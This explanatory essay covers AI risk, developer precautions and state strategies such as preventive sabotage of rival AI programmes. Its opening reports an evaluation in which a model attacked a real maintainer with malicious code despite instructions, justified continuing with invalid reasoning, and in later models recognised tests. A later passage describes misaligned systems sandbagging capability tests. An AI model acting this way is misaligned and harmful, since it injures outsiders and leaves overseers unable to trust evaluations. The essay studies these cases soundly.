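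Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI with simulated responses in place of the real internet. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed, even though it usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

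A model's answers about right and wrong can therefore be as poor a guide to its conduct as a government's promises of peace. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the clearly invalid reasons always favoured carrying on. They suspect that the model was biased towards finishing its task, which is different from a wish to hurt anyone.

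They then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic, later models | Opus 5 | 1% |
| | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
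| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rate rose with capability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and across the three OpenAI models. One likely reason is that when Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm it would do. A more capable model with the same tendency would get past more of those obstacles. Capability in such cases makes the harmful tendency easier to act on but does not create it, so a forecast of greater capability is much more worrying once tests have found the tendency.

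Two of these comparisons are less certain than they look. Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could process, so longer runs might have raised its rate. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described the results it received as fabricated, and the model might behave differently if it treated them as real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating harmful conduct in a simulation as important evidence, because the output of some models also describes real use as a simulation.

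The later Claude models attacked far less, but their outputs also mentioned much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as intended. That possibility came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. A fair reading is that greater capability does not make attacks inevitable, but that nobody has yet shown the newer models would behave as well when they treated the situation as real.

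As with a state's weapons, the expected loss from AI models grows as they become able to do more damage, even if they misbehave no more often. This is a reason to strengthen safeguards.

### Why caution with an AI system can need less evidence

A developer worried about its next model can delay training it, restrict its access or monitor it more closely. These measures kill nobody, and the developer can reverse them. They also give no rival state a reason to retaliate, and a delay cannot turn a system's aims hostile when the system does not yet exist.

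The rule for when to strike, p > K/(sL), also works for precautions. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm (L), and a delay does 1 unit (K) and removes a twentieth of the danger (s). The delay is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe (p) is above 2%. A war that does 200 units of harm and has an even chance of removing the danger is worthwhile only if p is above 40%, even if the war carries no risk of causing another disaster. A developer could therefore reasonably delay on a forecast far too weak to justify an attack on another country's AI programme.

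Several developers have built this idea into their policies as *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they expect to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, updated the company's thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A threshold lets a company act before it knows what a model is inclined to do. One limitation listed in the report is that capabilities and tendencies might both change suddenly as models grow. A model could then pass a threshold before the company's tests gave any warning.

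Thresholds can also affect the evidence they depend on. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a misaligned system might deliberately do badly on a capability test. A system would have a reason to underperform if it expected a high score to bring tighter control, just as a state might hide a weapons programme if it expected disclosure to invite an attack. Developers can train a model to show its full ability on tasks that people know how to do, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this training fails for abilities no human has.

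Anthropic went further in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also proposed blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

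OpenAI based its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier on evidence about that model's conduct, whereas Anthropic was delaying a model that nobody had trained. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's greater abilities against unauthorised behaviour. Both decisions are defensible because a delay does so much less harm than an attack.

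A precaution with small drawbacks can still achieve very little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled Anthropic's delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If a delay removes a thousandth of the danger in the example above, it is not worthwhile at any probability below 100%. The benefit of Anthropic's delay probably depends on what the company does with the six weeks, since better security could reduce the danger even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

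Longer delays could achieve more but would have greater drawbacks. Amodei considers six weeks substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about a deal to slow down. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

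## Whether states should strike a rival's AI programme

A government that slows down its own AI companies may still fear a rival that does not. Lifland would try to negotiate with the rival, but a government could also stop the rival's programme by force, or threaten to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that great powers will do this if one of them tries on its own to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks), and argues that the threat could keep every state from trying.

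They named this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. The argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state.
2. Its rivals would see the danger in time to act.
3. They could sabotage the project.
4. Because each state expects sabotage, none will try to get superintelligence first.

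Step 1 is an unusually bold capability forecast, because the AI would have to give its owner a way round other countries' nuclear weapons, for example by locating all their submarines and mobile launchers. Steps 2 and 3 are also capability forecasts, but about what spies and saboteurs will be able to do.

The argument also needs an assumption about how the leading state would use its power. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a monopoly on superintelligence could leave "the fate of rivals subject to its will", which describes what that state could do but leaves open what it would choose to do. They offer no evidence that any particular government would crush its rivals. They rely instead on the claim that no great power would agree to live at another's mercy. As in the commitment problem, rivals fear a state that no longer needs to keep its promises.

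Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to begin with spying and then turn to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data so that a model turns out worse than its developers intended. They expect open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply to come next, and think that missile strikes, a further escalation, would probably be unnecessary.

They also propose ways to stop sabotage from growing into war. States could agree in advance on what each kind of attack means, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. To protect secrets, an AI inspector might examine a rival's code and report only whether the rival was building a forbidden model.

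### A rival that succeeds and a rival that fails

Hendrycks and colleagues fear two outcomes. A rival might use superintelligence against other countries, or it might lose control of the system, which could then harm everyone. They think a state would probably lose control if it rushed to hand all its AI research to AI systems, with each generation designing the next.

If the danger is loss of control, a peaceful state with careless engineers may be as dangerous as an aggressive one, so a capability forecast can be alarming even if it contains no information about the state's intentions. The risk then depends on how the AI system would behave and how well its developers could control it.

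Suppose a rival has a 15% chance of losing control of its system and, if it keeps control, a 10% chance of using it to subjugate others. The chance of one or the other is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10, or 23.5%. Proof that the rival was peaceful would reduce this only to 15%, and proof that it could control the system would reduce it to 10%, so a government that fears both outcomes needs both kinds of evidence.

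A state that justifies a strike by citing the risk of an accident should be willing to limit its own AI too. If it wrecks a rival's data centres and then hurries to build the same system itself, its own programme could cause the disaster instead.

### Whether sabotage would deter

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney restated the argument for a case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Delaney then estimated how likely each claim is to be true, given the ones before it:

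| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China's attacks then delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that events unfold as the theory predicts. They also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The figures are one analyst's judgements, but they show that someone can find each step fairly plausible and still expect the whole plan to fail.

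One difficulty is that a leading state could add computing power in steps that each seem too small to justify a response, leaving its rival no obvious point at which to attack. Delaney replies that an unclear limit can still deter, as when Russia has to guess what would make a NATO country shoot down a Russian aircraft. Delaney adds that an attacker can begin with minor sabotage, which shows the other side what the attacker will not tolerate and leaves time to negotiate.

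These replies help to explain how a threat could work without a precise limit, but they do less to address the risk of mistakes. Both sides can see an aircraft cross a border, but a foreign intelligence service may not know whether a large training run will produce a superintelligence or better office software.

The target might also be out of reach, since a state could move its computers underground or spread the work over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction. Delaney adds that most computing power is still concentrated in places that are fairly easy to attack. China might also leave the United States unable to trust its own models by planting hidden faults in them, or merely claiming to have done so.

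This seems right for now but may not stay true. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect better algorithms to eventually make it possible to develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. A state could then no longer stop a rival's programme by attacking a small set of buildings.

MAIM also requires AI companies to remain vulnerable. Delaney points out that its supporters might want companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that could neither watch a project nor hack it might resort to missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect their models from terrorists. An intermediate level of security might keep out most criminals but not China's best hackers. As AI makes hacking easier, the range of security levels that would do this will probably narrow.

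Nuclear weapons may also give China less reason to attack. Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could disable a large nuclear arsenal before its owner used it, since dozens of warheads might survive. If so, China has less to fear from American superintelligence. But an attack on the United States would be extremely dangerous in any case. Chinese leaders would attack only if they believed both that AI will soon overcome nuclear deterrence and that, until then, fear of nuclear war will stop the Americans from retaliating too strongly.

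### How likely a preventive attack is

The RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies it to AGI. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* presents the same approach and considers three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. States appear more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

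The rule for when to strike, p > K/(sL), suggests why this might be so. A state that already had AGI could use it to make an attack more likely to succeed (a higher s) and less harmful to itself (a lower K). It would also know what it stood to lose. A state that was behind would have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a prediction. If this is the reason, MAIM concentrates on the less likely attacker, and its threats could make the leader even more likely to attack, because a leader that expected sabotage would have a motive to disable its rivals' hackers and missiles first.

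Beliefs about AI may matter as much as AI itself. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) wrote that states have an incentive for preventive war if they *believe* AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage. According to the newsletter Import AI, this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. A leader who learns how powerful AI could become may take its dangers more seriously, but may also start to consider attacking.

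Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that such a war will happen. Many policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a programme. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless.

That last reason would disappear if the research stopped looking harmless. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Taiwan's factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could also make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. In such a war, China would have reasons to fight besides a forecast about AI.

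### The "suicide region"

A state that fears losing the race might rush its own system into use instead of attacking its rival. Tan (2025, revised 2026) modelled this choice in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and concluded that a worse potential catastrophe does not make the racers more careful.

Let V be the value of AGI to the state that deploys it first, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and D the loss each state suffers if it is not. Suppose the second state gets no share of the benefits. The first state then expects

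πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the second expects −(1 − π)D, because a disaster would ruin it as well. The term for the disaster is the same for both, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever

V > I/π

In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that waits can preserve the peace. If V is now the value of disarming the enemy, π the chance that a first strike succeeds and D the loss from retaliation, striking is better only when

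V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π

In the standoff, a larger D makes a state more cautious. If I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 100, the threshold is 37.5 in the standoff and 12.5 in the AI race. If D rises to 1,000, the standoff threshold rises to 262.5, while the AI race threshold stays at 12.5.

A state that faced no race would deploy AGI only if it expected to gain overall. When the second state gets nothing, the formula for the value AGI must exceed is the same as in the standoff, so this threshold is also 37.5 when D is 100. Tan calls the gap between this threshold and the lower one in the race the "suicide region". If D is 100 and AGI is worth 20, for example, a state expects to lose 14 by deploying AGI but 20 by letting its rival deploy first, so it deploys.

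The reasoning depends on the assumption that the rival will certainly deploy if you wait. Let r be the probability that it will. The threshold for going first is then

V > (I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D)/π

| Chance that the rival deploys if you wait | Threshold if D = 100 | Threshold if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

Even a 10% chance that the rival would hold back makes the size of the disaster matter again. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race has already begun. But a rival may be hurrying only because it expects you to hurry, in which case it could slow down if you did. Tan accepts that a state could return to ordinary caution if reliable monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy for a long time.

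(Tan's paper also contains two errors. It gives the wrong sign for how the gap changes with D, and a condition for the region's existence that does not follow from its equations. When the second state gets nothing, the region exists whenever D is above zero and safety is uncertain. The main result survives.)

Things get worse if each side thinks it is the more careful one. If you believe your system has an 80% chance of being safe and your rival's only 70%, a larger potential disaster gives you more reason to deploy first. With D at 100, the threshold falls to zero, so you would deploy an AI that was worth nothing to you to keep your rival from deploying one you think is more dangerous.

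The second state in this model can only wait for the result, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it would sabotage the leader. Sabotage might reduce r and so make caution more attractive, but a verified agreement could do the same without provoking retaliation. Tan suggests sharing the benefits. If D is 100 and the second state is sure of 40% of the gains, the threshold for going first rises from 12.5 to 62.5, the best level for the two states together. A promise to share is useful only if the second state believes it.

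### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with a model in which both states choose whether to race or pause. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If there is one, everyone loses C. A racing state is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A pausing state can still win, and its system is always safe.

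If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

where P is its chance of winning when both make the same choice, s is the 85% chance that a racing winner's system is safe, and B is (1 − s)/σ. The smaller σ is, the more a racer's extra speed improves its chance of winning. A similar formula shows when a state should pause even if its rival races. For two equally capable states, the results are:

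| Winner's advantage (W) and σ | Only racing is stable if C is below | Only pausing is stable if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When C is between the two figures, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race otherwise. In the first row, a mutual pause becomes possible once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Anyone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction would surely put C higher than that.

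Unequal states face an extra problem, because the leader can be better off pausing while the weaker state is better off racing to catch up. In the model, this happens when W is 1, σ is 0.1, C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, and the leader would win 88% of contests in which both states made the same choice. An agreement would then need inspections or some benefit for the weaker state. The leader might also be tempted to sabotage the weaker state's programme, an option not included in the model.

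Roussel and colleagues interpret a larger σ as greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds it. The second row therefore shows what happens when luck matters more than speed, not when the whole project may fail. The assumption that a pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe is also generous.

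The comparison with Tan still shows that the prospect of the same shared disaster doesn't change the decision of a state that is sure its rival will go ahead, but can persuade a state to stop if its rival might stop too. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also found that adding shared risks such as misuse and loss of control to models of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

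### How a leading state could show restraint

A leading state can also try to give its rivals less reason to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to do so easily.

Ordinary costly signals are a poor way for a government to show that it is restrained. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 by dominating its rivals, a restrained one would gain nothing, and either would lose 20 in a preventive war. A restrained government would give up as much as 20 on a gesture that prevented the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 120, because preventing the war would also preserve its chance to gain 100 through domination, so it would make any gesture that a restrained government would make.

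A penalty for breaking the promise makes it less important which kind of government is in power, though it doesn't show which kind that is. If the United States would lose 110 by trying to dominate others, even an aggressive government would do better to leave them alone.

The trouble is that the penalty must still hurt after AI has made the United States far richer and stronger. A sum that seems enormous today might then be trivial. New leaders may also come to power, or the same leaders may want more once they can take it. Patell and Guest consider measures that deal with these problems to different degrees:

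| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular diplomacy | Breaking a promise would damage the country's reputation | A dominant state may not care |
| Rules that tell AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Models might refuse to help with an attack | Developers cannot yet make models obey reliably, and someone could retrain them |
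| A stronger role for Congress in decisions to use force | A president could not act alone so easily | Congress might approve |
| AI chips kept in a country outside American control | The host could seize or destroy them after an attack | The United States might take them back by force |
| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | The United States could not use them to strike first | Rivals would have to check that no other weapons existed |

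Keeping chips abroad seems the most promising of these, because the United States could still use them remotely while the country hosting them gained real leverage over it. But the idea is politically far-fetched, as Patell and Guest acknowledge. The first three measures are more practical but would not restrain a determined government by themselves. Some could even cause alarm. If Washington announced new oversight of secret AI weapons, its rivals might conclude that it was close to having such weapons.

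Restraint does not need to be fully credible to prevent an attack, though. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would be the first to gain it, and a 40% chance that it would then try to destroy their government. The overall chance of such an attempt is 10%. If L is 1,000, K is 30 and s is 0.5, they should attack when that chance is above 6%. Measures that eased their fear of American intentions enough to halve the 40% figure would bring the overall chance down to 5%, and they should hold back.

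These measures would do nothing about the other danger, that the United States might lose control of its AI. A rival that mainly feared this loss of control would want evidence about safety testing, not about the powers of Congress.

Recent American statements are hardly reassuring. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim, reported in September 2026, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A foreign government could take this as a boast about business or as a plan for domination. American conduct has not always matched the slogan, since the government has also let the chipmaker Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, but they worry that it may start to if Americans keep insisting that the two countries are in a race.

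### Uncertain dates

Nobody knows when superintelligence might arrive. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that estimates for AGI have since moved much earlier. Many people now expect it within a decade, and a few think it already exists. Governments can hardly treat AGI's arrival as a signal to attack if informed people disagree about whether it is already here.

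An attack that gained two years would be worth much less if superintelligence were 20 years away, because the rival would have plenty of time to rebuild. A long wait also leaves more time for false alarms. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that harmless research looks like the start of runaway AI improvement. A government that attacks at the first alarm has a 19% chance of attacking needlessly if the real danger is two years away, and an 88% chance if it is 20 years away.

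Uncertainty can also be a reason to act early, since superintelligence might arrive sooner than expected and a government that waits for proof may wait too long. This is a good argument for preparing now. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) recommends being ready to adapt to events that could come this decade, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI's progress. Inspections, better control of AI systems and defences against AI-enabled attacks would be useful whether superintelligence took three years or thirty, whereas a missile strike on a data centre would be useful only if it came at about the right time and hit a project that really was dangerous.
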